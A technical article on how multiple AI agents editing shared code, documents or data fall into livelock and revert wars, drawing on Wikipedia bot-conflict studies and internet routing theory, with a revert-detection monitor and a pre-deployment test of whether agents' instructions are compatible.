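# Preventing livelock and revert wars among AI agents that edit shared code, documents and data

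## How agents that follow their instructions end up undoing each other

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, such as a file editor or a command line. Developers now routinely run several agents at once on the same code, document, database or live system. Sometimes two agents repeatedly undo each other's edits, even though neither is faulty. For example, one agent changes a setting, another changes it back, and the first finds its change gone and makes it again. The bots that maintain Wikipedia, which are much simpler programs, got into such loops long before language models could edit anything.

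A *shared artifact* is anything that more than one agent can change, such as a code repository, a document, a database or a running system. A *revert* is an edit that undoes someone's change by restoring an earlier state of the artifact. A single revert is routine. In a *revert war*, two or more agents repeatedly revert each other's changes, and no change lasts. This is one form of *livelock*, in which agents keep acting in response to one another but none makes progress.

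Livelock is easy to confuse with *deadlock*, in which agents wait for one another in a circle and none can act. For example, agent 1 holds the test file and waits for the configuration file, while agent 2 holds the configuration file and waits for the test file. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge explain that threads, the strands of execution within a program, sleep when deadlocked but keep executing without progress when livelocked. A language-model agent costs little while it sleeps, but a livelocked one keeps incurring charges for model calls. In *starvation*, the group as a whole makes progress, but one agent never gets its turn, perhaps because faster agents always change the file before it can finish.

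Edsger Dijkstra addressed livelock before it had that name. In *Solution of a problem in concurrent programming control* (1965), he refused to accept any scheme in which computers could go on saying "After you" to one another for ever, however improbable that was. Ho, Smith and Hand complained in *On Deadlock, Livelock, and Forward Progress* (2005) that later writers used "livelock" loosely. One of the senses they list fits revert wars well: every process runs successfully, but the application as a whole is stuck in a loop, as when a browser loads page A, which redirects to page B, which redirects to page A. From outside, a livelocked agent looks much like a busy one because, as they also point out, nobody can recognise a lack of progress without knowing what the program was supposed to achieve.

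### How a language-model agent edits

A coding agent handles a request in a loop. The model reasons about the task and calls a tool, the tool's result is added to the model's context, and the model reasons again, until it returns a final answer. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded this loop in about 4,300 working sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. A request took 8.8 model calls, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes on average, though the median request needed only two tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn of Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents run for hours or even days.

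Most of the trouble comes from the delay between an agent reading shared material and writing to it. In *Position* (2026), a paper that urges builders of multi-agent systems to borrow from database theory, Yang, Li and colleagues describe a "temporal asymmetry" in which the model thinks for seconds or minutes while a simple tool call finishes in milliseconds. Measurements of this split vary. Model inference took 71–98% of the running time in *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), but only 40–45% in *AgentCgroup* (2026), where start-up and tools, especially running tests, took the rest. Zhu and colleagues found that the 4% of tool calls lasting over a minute made up 85% of all tool time. The split hardly matters for conflicts between agents, because an agent that waits ten minutes for a test run is as far out of date as one that spends ten minutes thinking.

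Two agents are more likely to overlap when the gap between reading a file and writing to it is longer. Suppose each agent starts at a random moment within the same hour $h$, immediately reads the same file, and writes to it after a gap $g$. The chance that one reads while the other is between its read and its write is $1-(1-g/h)^2$. This is about 1 in 180,000 for a gap of ten milliseconds, as for an ordinary program, and about 13% for a gap of four minutes.

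An agent's view is what it believes about the artifact during the gap, and this view does not update by itself. Lyu and colleagues trace this to the way agents store what they read. The model's working text only grows, so a value returned by a tool stays there as a premise for everything that follows. If an agent read $x = 5$ and another agent has since set $x$ to 7, the first agent will keep reasoning with 5 until it reads $x$ again or is notified of the change. A *stale view* is a belief based on an earlier read that another agent's edit has since made false.

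Yang and colleagues describe two kinds of accident. In a *stale read*, agent A reads the file `utils.py`, sees a function called `f_A`, and starts writing a program that uses it. Meanwhile, agent B tidies up `utils.py` and renames the function `func_A`. Each agent completes its task correctly given what it had seen, but A's program calls a function that no longer exists. In a *lost update*, two agents read the same version of a file. One speeds up a function, the other fixes a bug elsewhere in the file, and each writes the whole file back. The later write silently erases the earlier change. *S-Bus* (2026) reports that three common frameworks for building groups of agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rule about which agent has the right to write a piece of shared text.

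Both accidents have happened in practice. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) and asked them to make it compile the Linux kernel. The agents shared this goal, but the kernel was one giant task. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so having 16 of them did not help.

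Lyu and colleagues recorded a stale read involving two agents that never wrote to the same thing. On a cluster of cloud services, agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty software image, and agent B had to make a trial copy of one service. A listed the services to repair before the copy existed, and B copied the service before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty image. This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other began (in database terms, the run was not serializable).

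A single lost update or stale read turns into a revert war only when the agents run again. A monitoring agent might wake every ten minutes, for example, and in a harness like Carlini's, a loop starts a new session as soon as the last one ends.

### A simple model

Let $X$ be the set of all states the artifact can be in. Agent $i$ has a repair rule $r_i$ and a set $A_i$ of states it accepts, which are the states its instructions do not require it to change. When the agent reads a state $x$ in $A_i$, it leaves the artifact alone, so $r_i(x) = x$. Otherwise, it changes the state to $r_i(x)$, which is in $A_i$. A *jointly acceptable state* is one that every agent accepts.

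The artifact can stop changing only when it reaches a state that every agent accepts. In any other state, at least one agent will find something to fix the next time it checks, and will fix it.

Every agent in this model is individually correct, in the sense that each repair turns the state the agent read into one it accepts. The group can still fail to settle if the sets of accepted states don't overlap, if the repairs don't lead into the overlap, or if an agent's repair is based on a state that is no longer current. Testing the agents one by one checks for none of these problems, and their logs will show only successful repairs.

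### No jointly acceptable state exists

Suppose a web service has a timeout, the number of seconds it waits before giving up on a request. One agent must keep the timeout at 30 so that users do not wait too long, and another must keep it at 60 so that slow reports can finish. Their sets of acceptable values, $A_1 = \{30\}$ and $A_2 = \{60\}$, have no value in common, so the setting alternates between 30 and 60 for as long as both agents keep checking it.

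Agents with conflicting instructions will keep reverting each other's changes even if each one reads the current value before it writes, takes its turn, and leaves a note explaining the change. Lyu and colleagues say their coordination method doesn't cover cases like this. They assume that tasks are well-posed, meaning that whatever order the agents work in, each starts from a state in which it can succeed. When that assumption fails, they class the result as a failure of specification.

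Three agents' instructions can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* (2009) retells an old example from internet routing called the "Bad Gadget". Three routers send traffic to the same destination. Each can go direct, but prefers to go through one neighbour as long as that neighbour goes direct. Router 1 prefers to go through 3, router 2 through 1, and router 3 through 2. If router 1 goes direct, router 2 goes through 1. Router 3 then loses its preferred route and goes direct, so router 1 switches to going through 3. That makes router 2 go direct, so router 3 switches to going through 2, and router 1 has to go direct again. The routers therefore keep changing routes forever. Any two of the three preferences can be satisfied together, so comparing the routers' rules only in pairs would not reveal the problem. *A Survey on BGP Issues and Solutions* (2009)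 attributes such oscillation to the interaction between several networks' policies rather than to any single policy.

### The repairs miss a state that everyone would accept

Suppose a project's installation guide has room for a short list of commands. Agent 1 must make sure the guide works on Linux, and agent 2 must make sure it works on Windows. Let $p$ be a guide with only the Linux command, $q$ a guide with only the Windows command, and $s$ a guide with both. Agent 1 accepts the guides in $A_1 = \{p, s\}$ and agent 2 accepts those in $A_2 = \{q, s\}$, so $s$ would satisfy both agents.

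Suppose each agent makes the obvious repair. Agent 1 replaces the Windows command with a Linux command, turning $q$ into $p$, and Agent 2 does the reverse. The only possible move from $p$ is to $q$, and the only possible move from $q$ is back to $p$, so neither agent ever tries $s$. According to the routing survey, the same can happen in networks, where a protocol may be unable to find a stable solution even though one exists.

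The instructions here are compatible, and the repair rules cause the war. If agent 1 turned $q$ into $s$ instead, the war would end at the next edit. Language models also don't repair the same state in the same way every time, so they may reach $s$ even when a fixed rule would not. If each repair has a probability $\varepsilon$ of producing $s$, the agents will reach it after $1/\varepsilon$ repairs on average, which is two repairs when $\varepsilon$ is a half and a thousand when it is one in a thousand. This variation can't settle the conflict over a timeout of 30 or 60, because no state satisfies both instructions.

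### The agents act at the same moment

Suppose two files must contain the same name, but one contains foo and the other bar. Either name is acceptable. Agent 1 maintains the first file and agent 2 the second, and each fixes a mismatch by copying the other file's name into its own. If only agent 1 acts, both files end up with bar. But if both agents read before either writes, agent 1 writes bar and agent 2 writes foo, so the names swap and still don't match. If both agents then try to fix the new mismatch and again read before either writes, the names swap back.

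Both agents accept exactly the same states here, and either repair alone would reach one of them. They fail only because each agent repairs a state that the other is about to change. Their writes never collide, because each agent edits only its own file.

Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015) proved in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* that this problem extends beyond the two-file example. Their result covers any group of participants with fixed reaction rules, where each rule depends only on what the others did recently, not on the participant's own actions. If such a group has two or more states in which it could settle, then from some starting point there is a fair schedule, one that never stops giving every participant turns, under which it never settles. The two-file example meets these conditions because it could settle with both files saying "foo"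 or both saying "bar". The paper also applies the result to people who adopt whatever technology most of their friends use, which is equivalent to the two-file example when there are only two friends.

The theorem shows that a bad schedule exists, but not that one is likely. Jaggard and colleagues show that the result fails if a participant may take its own action into account or remember the whole history. A language-model agent can do both within a session, so the theorem does not mean it must loop. But the agent can lose that memory. Carlini's harness started every session in a fresh container with no context, and Zhu and colleagues found that about one session in ten replaced its earlier text with a summary at least once. An agent that has lost its memory in either way may not know that it already made an edit that was later undone, unless it reads the artifact's history.

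Telling agents about each other's changes can keep them from ever finishing. Lyu and colleagues give the example of one agent that must set $x$ to half of $y$ and another that must set $y$ to half of $x$. Suppose both numbers start at 8. If the agents work one after the other, $x$ becomes 4, $y$ becomes 2, and both are done. But if they work at the same time, and each recalculates whenever the system reports a change to a number it used, they reach 4 and 4, then 2 and 2, then 1 and 1, and never stop. The notifications turn a one-time instruction to set $x$ to half of $y$ into a requirement to keep it there. Combined with the matching requirement for $y$, this can be satisfied only when both numbers are zero, which repeated halving never reaches.

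### What a change of timing can cure

A change of timing is anything that alters when the agents read and write but still gives every agent its turns, such as a queue, a pause or a period of exclusive access. In the two-file example, the conflict ends once one agent reads and writes without the other acting in between. This can happen by chance. If the agents overlap in each round with probability $c$, they swap the names $c/(1-c)$ times on average before one of them acts alone, which is once when $c$ is 0.5 and nine times when $c$ is 0.9. Long reasoning increases $c$ and makes each round use more compute.

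No schedule resolves the timeout conflict, because every value violates at least one agent's instructions. A longer pause between edits wastes less work, but it may hide the conflict from whoever watches the logs. Scheduling doesn't help with the installation guide either, because the agents' repairs only change $p$ to $q$ and $q$ back to $p$, whatever order they take turns in. The guide is still much easier to fix, since one agent only has to learn what the other requires, whereas fixing the timeout requires someone with authority over both agents to change an instruction.

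When the cause of a loop is unclear, a rough test is to run the agents strictly one at a time, with each agent rereading the artifact before it writes. If the edits die down, timing caused the conflict. If they continue, better coordination will not end them, and either an instruction or the way an agent makes repairs has to change.

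## Recognising a revert war in the edit history

A revert usually means that someone corrected a mistake, and even a long run of reverts can be routine. The best evidence on how to tell a revert war from ordinary maintenance comes from Wikipedia, which keeps old versions of its pages and has let bots edit them for over twenty years. Two research teams studied how often these rule-based bots undid one another's edits and drew nearly opposite conclusions from overlapping records.

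### A hundred reverts per bot

In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They computed a hash of each article's full text after every edit. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. Identical texts have the same hash, and different texts almost certainly have different ones. If a new version's hash matched an earlier version's, the editor had restored the earlier text exactly, which researchers call an *identity revert*.

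Over the decade, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other humans about 3 times each. The average per bot was 24 on the German edition and 185 on the Portuguese. The bot averages are high mainly because bots edit so much. On the English edition, 0.2% of bots' edits were reverts of other bots, while 7.9% of humans' edits were reverts of other humans.

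The team also described how each pair of editors interacted over time. If editor $i$ reverted editor $j$ a total of $r_i$ times, and $j$ reverted $i$ a total of $r_j$ times, the three measures are:

- *Latency* is the average of $\log_{10}\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the number of seconds between one revert and the next.
- *Imbalance* is $|r_i-r_j|/(r_i+r_j)$, which is 0 if both reverted equally often and 1 if only one of them ever did.
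- *Reciprocity* is the number of times the reverting switched from one editor to the other, divided by $r_i+r_j-1$, the largest number of switches possible.

For example, if two bots take turns reverting each other, for 41 reverts in total, the imbalance is about 0.02 and the reciprocity is 1. If one bot reverts 41 of another bot's edits and is never reverted in return, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0.

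Bots reverted each other more slowly than humans did, but were more likely to return a revert. The typical gap between reverts was a month for bots, whereas human gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. At least one revert was returned in 46% of the English bot pairs, compared with 9% of the human pairs. Yasseri (2025), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, attributes the slow pace to bots crawling through articles in a nearly random order, so that two bots with conflicting rules seldom meet.

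These measures combine a pair's reverts across all articles. If bot A reverts bot B while cleaning up one page, and B reverts A while cleaning up another, their reverts look mutual even though each page had only one.

### Most of the reverts were upkeep

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study on seven language editions with data up to 2016. They counted the reverts between each pair of bots separately for each article. Of 244,793 bot-bot reverts on English articles, 93.2% drew no revert in return on the same article. Another 5.3% came from pairs in which each bot reverted the other once. Only 1.46% came from pairs that reverted each other more than twice on one article. Half of the English reverts undid an edit more than 138 days old.

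Both authors had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years, and they examined individual cases to find out what the bots were doing. Many were repairing redirects, pages that only forward readers to another title. In February 2009, an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot pointed an old redirect to the new title. Seven months later, another editor changed the title back, so DarknessBot pointed the redirect back. This edit counts as a revert because it restored the redirect's earlier text exactly, but both bots were running the same code to do the same job, and the correct target had changed between their edits. Redirect repairs like these made up 45% of the bot-bot reverts on English Wikipedia articles, and maintaining links between language editions made up another 49%.

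The largest apparent attack, in which Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots over about 20 days in March 2013, was also maintenance. Addbot was removing links that were redundant because Wikidata, a central database, now stored them. Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group had approved the job beforehand.

Some routine maintenance produces the same back-and-forth edits as a revert war. When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice, and another removes it when the lock expires. Bots also add suspected vandals to a list for administrators, and other bots delete the entries once an administrator has dealt with them. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 bot-bot reverts on the page that holds this list.

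One study estimated how many bot-bot reverts on articles were real conflicts. It first kept only reverts where the same two bots had more than one revert on the same article, then dropped any that came 180 days or more after the edit they undid. It sorted the rest by edit summary, the short note explaining an edit's purpose, using more than 60 text patterns and checking random samples by hand. This left 3,007 possible conflicts across the seven languages studied, or about 0.5% of all bot-bot reverts on articles.

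Geiger and Halfaker's interpretation is more convincing because they checked what the bots were doing. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between languages. But they were right that bots can revert each other for years, as at least one pair did.

### The real wars and their causes

Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012. Mathbot updated lists of mathematics articles every day and wrote each title twice, once as the link's target and once as the text to display. Every month or two, FrescoBot removed the duplicates, and Mathbot restored them at its next update. The developers did not disagree. The shorter links served Mathbot's purpose of listing the articles equally well, so they were acceptable to both sides, but Mathbot's method of updating kept undoing them. The war ended after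 someone raised it on a talk page and a developer fixed the code.

Another dispute over Mathbot's lists came from a real conflict between instructions. Mathematics editors wanted the lists to include links to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a title. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, so other bots replaced them, and Mathbot put them back. No single list could satisfy both sides, and the editors took two months and 17,500 words of debate to agree on separate lists.

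A software bug caused the fastest war. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add links to archived copies of dead web pages, but it deleted part of each reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the references, and CyberBot II broke them again. They made 41 reverts in four days on the article about the Central African Republic's foreign relations, and 396 across 15 pages. Their instructions were compatible, since a complete reference with an archive link would have satisfied both. Testing CyberBot II by itself could have revealed the fault, but testing agents separately can't reveal a war in which each agent works correctly on its own.

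RussBot and Cydebot reverted each other's edits because their instructions conflicted, even though no two people disagreed. In August 2009, editors decided that the category "Super NES games" should use the console's full name. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to update the category page that RussBot relied on, which still gave the short name as correct. RussBot moved the articles back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer noticed the conflict quickly and removed the outdated redirect.

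Better timing would not have ended any of these wars. Wikipedia's bots may visit the same page weeks apart, so they rarely act at the same moment. Language-model agents often take minutes between reading and writing, so timing probably causes more loops among them.

### Building a detector

A monitor can look for revert wars in the record of writes to a shared artifact. Checking each agent's own log is not enough, because an agent that starts a fresh session for every task may make only one edit per session and never seem to repeat itself. The monitor works as follows:

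1. After each write, store a hash of the new state, the name of the agent and the time.
2. Ignore the write if it changed nothing. Otherwise, look for the same hash among the last 15 states. If it is there, the agent has reverted every other agent that wrote since that state.
3. Count the revert for each pair of agents involved, and discard reverts that are older than a set time window.
4. Raise an alarm when a pair reaches three reverts and each agent has made at least one of them.

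*Research:Revert*, a Wikimedia guide to detecting reverts, describes the limit of 15 states as common practice. If two agents change a timeout from 30 to 60, back to 30, to 60 and to 30 again, the last three writes are all reverts, and the third revert triggers the alarm. *TIDE* (2026), a method for evaluating single agents, supports this threshold of three reverts. It counts an agent as looping only if the agent repeats the same cycle twice in a row, not if it returns to an earlier state and then tries something new. In the timeout example, the second cycle ends with the third revert.

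Step 2 counts every agent that wrote in between so that it can detect loops with three or more members. Both Wikipedia studies attributed each revert to a single pair of editors. Under that rule, no two routers would ever appear to revert each other in the Bad Gadget example, where three routers keep changing one another's best route.

The time window has to suit the slower agent. *Research:Revert* notes that researchers often count only reverts made within 48 hours, because nearly all reverts on English Wikipedia happen by then. That limit would have excluded FrescoBot's reverts in its war with Mathbot. A window of two or three times the slower agent's usual interval between visits is long enough to include a full cycle. For agents that wake every ten minutes, this is about half an hour. AnomieBOT and CyberBot II averaged a revert every 2.3 hours on their worst page, so the alarm would have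 sounded within about seven hours, before the last 38 reverts.

The monitor should also hash each setting, function or paragraph separately. If a third agent keeps adding lines elsewhere in the file, the whole file never returns to an earlier state, even if the timeout keeps switching between 30 and 60. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that matching whole pages exactly may have missed such conflicts, so their 0.5% figure could be too low.

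### How many alarms would be false

The Wikipedia figures show how much each filter helps. The last column is the same 3,007 possible conflicts divided by the number of reverts each rule flags.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Reverts flagged | Possible conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any revert of one bot by another | 561,936 | 0.5% |
| More than one revert between the same bots on the article | 33,832 | 8.9% |
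| The same, with each revert made within 180 days | 30,642 | 9.8% |

Even with both filters, about nine out of ten flagged reverts are false alarms. The 180-day limit makes little difference once the monitor requires repeated reverts. Edit summaries accounted for most of the sorting and identified 27,635 of the remaining reverts as routine. Raising the threshold from two reverts to three also helps. On English articles, 16,595 reverts belonged to pairs with at least two reverts on the same page, but only 3,583 belonged to pairs with at least three.

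The filters also miss some conflicts. Geiger and Halfaker classed about 3,400 of the English bot-bot reverts on articles (1.39%) as bot fights, but only 1,722 of these passed both filters. Some of the others may not have been wars, since the category includes a one-sided clean-up after a bot malfunctioned.

Reverts are also common in software projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of commits (saved sets of changes) by Claude Code and 1.6% of commits by humans. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found higher revert rates for pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes: 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% for humans and 14.5% for another agent, Devin.

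Suppose agents make 1,000 commits a day, and 1.1% of these are reverted. An alarm for every revert would sound 11 times a day. If 1.46% of the reverts belonged to pairs of agents with three or more reverts between them, as with editors on English Wikipedia, an alarm at the third revert would sound at most about once every 19 days. Agents that work closely together on one file may answer each other's reverts more often than Wikipedia editors do.

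Two further changes would remove many of the remaining false alarms. One is to exclude anything that is meant to switch back and forth, such as task queues, status fields and lock files. The other is to record what the agent was responding to, so that the monitor does not count it as a revert when an agent restores an old value because the specification has changed. Xqbot and DarknessBot would then have caused no alarm, since an editor had renamed the article between their edits. *DeLoop* (2026), which detects loops in single agents, uses a similar rule and counts a repeated tool call as a loop only if the result is also unchanged.

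Agents can help by noting which instruction led to each edit, but these notes can be wrong. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources". An alarm is therefore a reason to pause the agents and look at what they changed.

### When the text never repeats exactly

Exact matching works well on Wikipedia. *Research:Revert* cites one study in which exact matching found 94% of reverts, and another in which comparing the differences between versions found 12% more. Exact matching works less well for language models, which rarely write a long text the same way twice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most probable next word. This can happen because the number of other requests a server is handling can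 slightly change its calculations. The hashes will match if an agent restores a deleted function with a version-control command, but probably won't if it writes the function again from memory.

A reworded revert may still resemble the earlier version. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text 15 times, each time starting from the latest version. The results settled into a cycle in which each version resembled the one two steps back. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, this similarity averaged between 0.60 and 0.86 for English sentences, depending on the model. The cycle persisted when different models took turns. It also appeared when a model polished a text, so two agents that keep polishing the same document might go back and forth even if their instructions don't conflict.

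The monitor can look for such near-repeats by comparing edit distances, which measure how much one text must change to become another. Let $d_1$ be the distance from the new version to the previous one, and $d_2$ the distance to the version before that. An exact revert has $d_2/d_1 = 0$. If two agents each add ten new lines, $d_1$ is ten lines and $d_2$ is twenty, so the ratio is 2. With a prompt that demanded more variety, Wang and colleagues found an average distance of 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase and 0.33 between texts two steps apart, which gives a ratio of about 0.5. A ratio well below 1 suggests that an agent is undoing the last change. The right cutoff depends on the artifact.

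Some reverts do not resemble the earlier text. In one case in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), an agent replaced two shared files in a programming project with versions that organised the code differently. Neither file had returned to an earlier state, and the main agent had to reconcile the two designs. In another case, two agents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests. Version histories normally exclude such folders, so a monitor that reads only the history would miss the conflict.

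For code, it is often better to compare test results than text. Suppose one agent's edit makes test 12 pass and test 40 fail, and the other agent's edit does the opposite. The list of passing tests will alternate between two states, even if the agents write the code differently each time. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) shows that behaviour can stay constant while the text varies. One model, Mistral Medium, scored 0% for reproducing its output exactly, yet included all 28 required tests in each of 50 runs. Including a test does not mean the code passes it, so the monitor has to run the tests. It will miss conflicts that no test covers, and a test that fails at random can look like a revert.

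Settings are easier to compare because the monitor can read a configuration file as a list of names and values, ignore comments and formatting, and track each value separately. It can then detect a timeout that alternates between 30 and 60, even if the agents rewrite the comment beside it each time.

Documents have no tests or settings, so the monitor has to compare what they mean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests converting an agent's recent actions into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and treating the agent as stuck if consecutive actions have a similarity above 0.95. This is risky for detecting revert wars because two sentences that differ only by the word "not" can have very similar embeddings. A language model can instead read the last few versions and judge whether one agent is removing what another added. To limit the number of model calls,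 the monitor can request this judgment only when two agents have taken turns changing the same paragraph at least three times within the window.

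## Checking before deployment that the agents' instructions are compatible

A monitor can detect a revert war only after it has started. Developers can often find the cause before deployment if it lies in the agents' instructions or in how they make repairs, rather than in timing. Such conflicts persist even when the agents take turns, so running them in turn on the same copy of the artifact tends to expose the conflict.

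### The compatibility test

For two agents, A and B, the test goes as follows:

1. Run A on a copy of the artifact until it finishes, then run it again in a new session. If the second run changes anything, A does not accept its own work, and someone should fix its instructions first.
2. Run B on the result until it finishes.
3. Run A again. If it changes nothing, the agents have reached a jointly acceptable state.
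4. If A does change something, keep alternating for a few more rounds. The agents pass if the edits die out and fail if they don't.
5. Repeat the test with B going first, then repeat both orders several times on fresh copies.

The two agents that want different timeouts, 30 and 60, fail this test. So do the two that keep replacing each other's commands in the installation guide, even though a guide with both commands would satisfy them. To tell these cases apart, a developer can give one agent both sets of instructions, ask it for a version that meets them all, and run A and B on that version. If neither changes it, the instructions are compatible and only the repairs need fixing. If the agent finds no such version, the instructions probably conflict, though the agent may have missed one.

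The order of edits can matter when only one agent preserves the other's work. Suppose the Linux agent adds its command to the guide, while the Windows agent replaces whatever is there. If the Windows agent goes first, the Linux agent adds its command and the edits stop. If the Linux agent goes first, the Windows agent deletes the Linux command, and the Linux agent has to add it again.

The check does not cover timing. The two agents that copy a name from each other's file pass it easily, but they can still loop when they act at the same moment.

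A single test that finds no conflict is weak evidence that the instructions are compatible, because language models vary from run to run. If a conflict appears in 10% of tests, there is a 12% chance that 20 tests will all miss it, and it takes 29 tests to bring that chance below 5%. Each test needs at least four agent runs. At the average of 4.3 minutes per request in *TraceLab*, 29 tests would take about eight hours of agent time, though they can run in parallel on separate copies.

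### Why testing pairs is not enough

Suppose three agents look after a company's annual report, which can be a PDF ($a$), a web page ($b$) or a spreadsheet ($c$). Agent 1 must keep the text pleasant to read, which rules out the spreadsheet. Agent 2 must let readers copy the figures easily, which rules out the PDF. Agent 3 must let readers download the report as a single file, which rules out the web page. The sets of formats they accept are $A_1 = \{a, b\}$, $A_2 = \{b, c\}$ and $A_3 = \{a, c\}$.

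| | PDF ($a$) | Web page ($b$) | Spreadsheet ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | accepts | accepts | changes |
| Agent 2 | changes | accepts | accepts |
| Agent 3 | accepts | changes | accepts |

Each pair of agents has one format that both accept, so all three pairs can pass the test. But every format has one agent that will change it, so the three together never settle. When an artifact has only a few possible states, developers can build a table like this by running each agent on each state. A jointly acceptable state is one whose column shows that every agent accepts it.

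Testing pairs of agents is enough when each agent accepts a range of values for a single number, such as a timeout between 20 and 40 seconds. If the range with the highest minimum overlaps the range with the lowest maximum, that minimum is no greater than that maximum, and every agent accepts any value between the two.

In other cases, it is better to test the whole group. The agents take turns in a fixed order until a full rotation passes without a change to the artifact. For ten agents, this can replace 45 pairwise tests, because a state that all ten accept is also acceptable to every pair. If the group never settles, leaving out one agent at a time helps to find the conflict. In the annual report example, any two of the three agents can settle without the third.

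### Rings of preferences in internet routing

The theory of such conflicts comes largely from internet routing. The internet consists of thousands of independent networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce routes to one another. Each network sets its own preferences among these routes.

*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) describes this as a mathematical problem. Each router has a ranked list of acceptable routes to a destination. It can use a route through a neighbour only if the neighbour is currently using the rest of that route. A solution is a jointly acceptable state, in which every router has a route and none has a better one available.

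The Bad Gadget, the ring of three routers that never settles, has no solution. Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan (2005), in *Implications of Autonomy for the Expressiveness of Policy Routing*, write each route as a list of the points along it, with 0 as the destination. Router 1, for example, prefers 130 (through router 3) to 10 (direct). The routes then change as follows:

| Router 1 | Router 2 | Router 3 | What happens next |
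|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 210 | 30 | Router 1 switches to 130, so router 2 loses 210 and goes direct |
| 130 | 20 | 30 | Router 3 switches to 320, so router 1 loses 130 and goes direct |
| 10 | 20 | 320 | Router 2 switches to 210, so router 3 loses 320 and goes direct |
| 10 | 210 | 30 | The cycle starts again |

No other combination of routes would work either. In a solution, each router would use its direct route exactly when its preferred neighbour did not, so direct and indirect routes would have to alternate around the ring. That is impossible with an odd number of routers. A ring of two has two solutions, since either router can go direct while the other goes through it, but the routers may never reach either solution if they always switch at the same moment.

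Griffin and colleagues proved that deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore gave a simpler condition that guarantees stability, based on a pattern called a *dispute wheel*.

A dispute wheel is a ring of routers $u_0, \dots, u_{k-1}$. Each router $u_i$ has its own route to the destination, $Q_i$, called a spoke. It also has a path $R_i$ along the rim to the next router, and it ranks the combined route $R_iQ_{i+1}$ at least as high as $Q_i$. In the Bad Gadget, the spokes are the three direct routes. If a network contains no dispute wheel, it has exactly one solution, the routers always reach it, and they still settle after any links fail. This condition is not necessary, because some networks with a dispute wheel also always settle, as *BGP Converges to stable solution in Interdomain routing* (2010) points out.

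Dispute wheels cannot occur if every router prefers lower-cost routes and all routers use the same positive costs. Let $c$ be the cost of a route. A dispute wheel would require $c(R_i) + c(Q_{i+1}) \le c(Q_i)$ for every router in the ring. Adding these inequalities cancels the $c(Q_i)$ terms and leaves $\sum_i c(R_i) \le 0$, which is impossible because every cost is positive.

AI agents that take turns editing can't loop if every edit must reduce one shared score, such as the number of failing tests, because returning the artifact to an earlier state would raise the score. The agents may still stop at a state that doesn't satisfy all of their instructions.

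These shared rules limit each participant's choices. Feamster and colleagues proved that if networks can freely set their own preferences and hide routes from neighbours, guaranteeing stability essentially requires them to rank routes by length. An earlier proposal by Gao and Rexford allows more freedom but relies on a hierarchy of customers and providers, in which networks prefer their customers' routes. Feamster and colleagues describe a 2001 case in which that rule would have forced the company Verio to change its route preferences because it signed a new contract with another network.

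Checking the preferences directly is also difficult because, as Griffin and colleagues observed, network operators rarely publish them in full. Agents from different companies may likewise have private instructions. The compatibility test still works then, because the tester only has to run the agents. The test should include some service failures, since agents that agree while every service is available might conflict when one goes down. Griffin and colleagues give a similar example of a network that has a solution until one link fails.

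### Controllers that share an object

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, relies on programs called controllers. Each controller repeatedly compares the system's actual state with a desired state and corrects any difference, much like the monitoring agents in earlier examples.

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, wrote three Kubernetes controllers and proved with a computer that each works correctly. If $d$ describes the desired state, the property they proved is

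$$\Box\,\text{desire}(d) \leadsto \Box\,\text{match}(d),$$

where $\Box$ means "from now on" and $\leadsto$ means "eventually leads to". If the desired state stops changing, the controller will eventually reach it and then keep the system there. This holds even if the controller crashes or its requests fail any number of times, provided that the failures eventually stop. The team estimates that the property excludes 69% of the bugs that two recent testing tools found in popular controllers.

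The proof also assumes that other controllers will eventually stop competing for the same object. For example, a built-in Kubernetes controller keeps updating the status of an object that the verified controller needs to change. Only one of two simultaneous updates can succeed, so the verified controller's update could fail every time. Sun and colleagues assume that the built-in controller eventually pauses until the verified controller's update succeeds.

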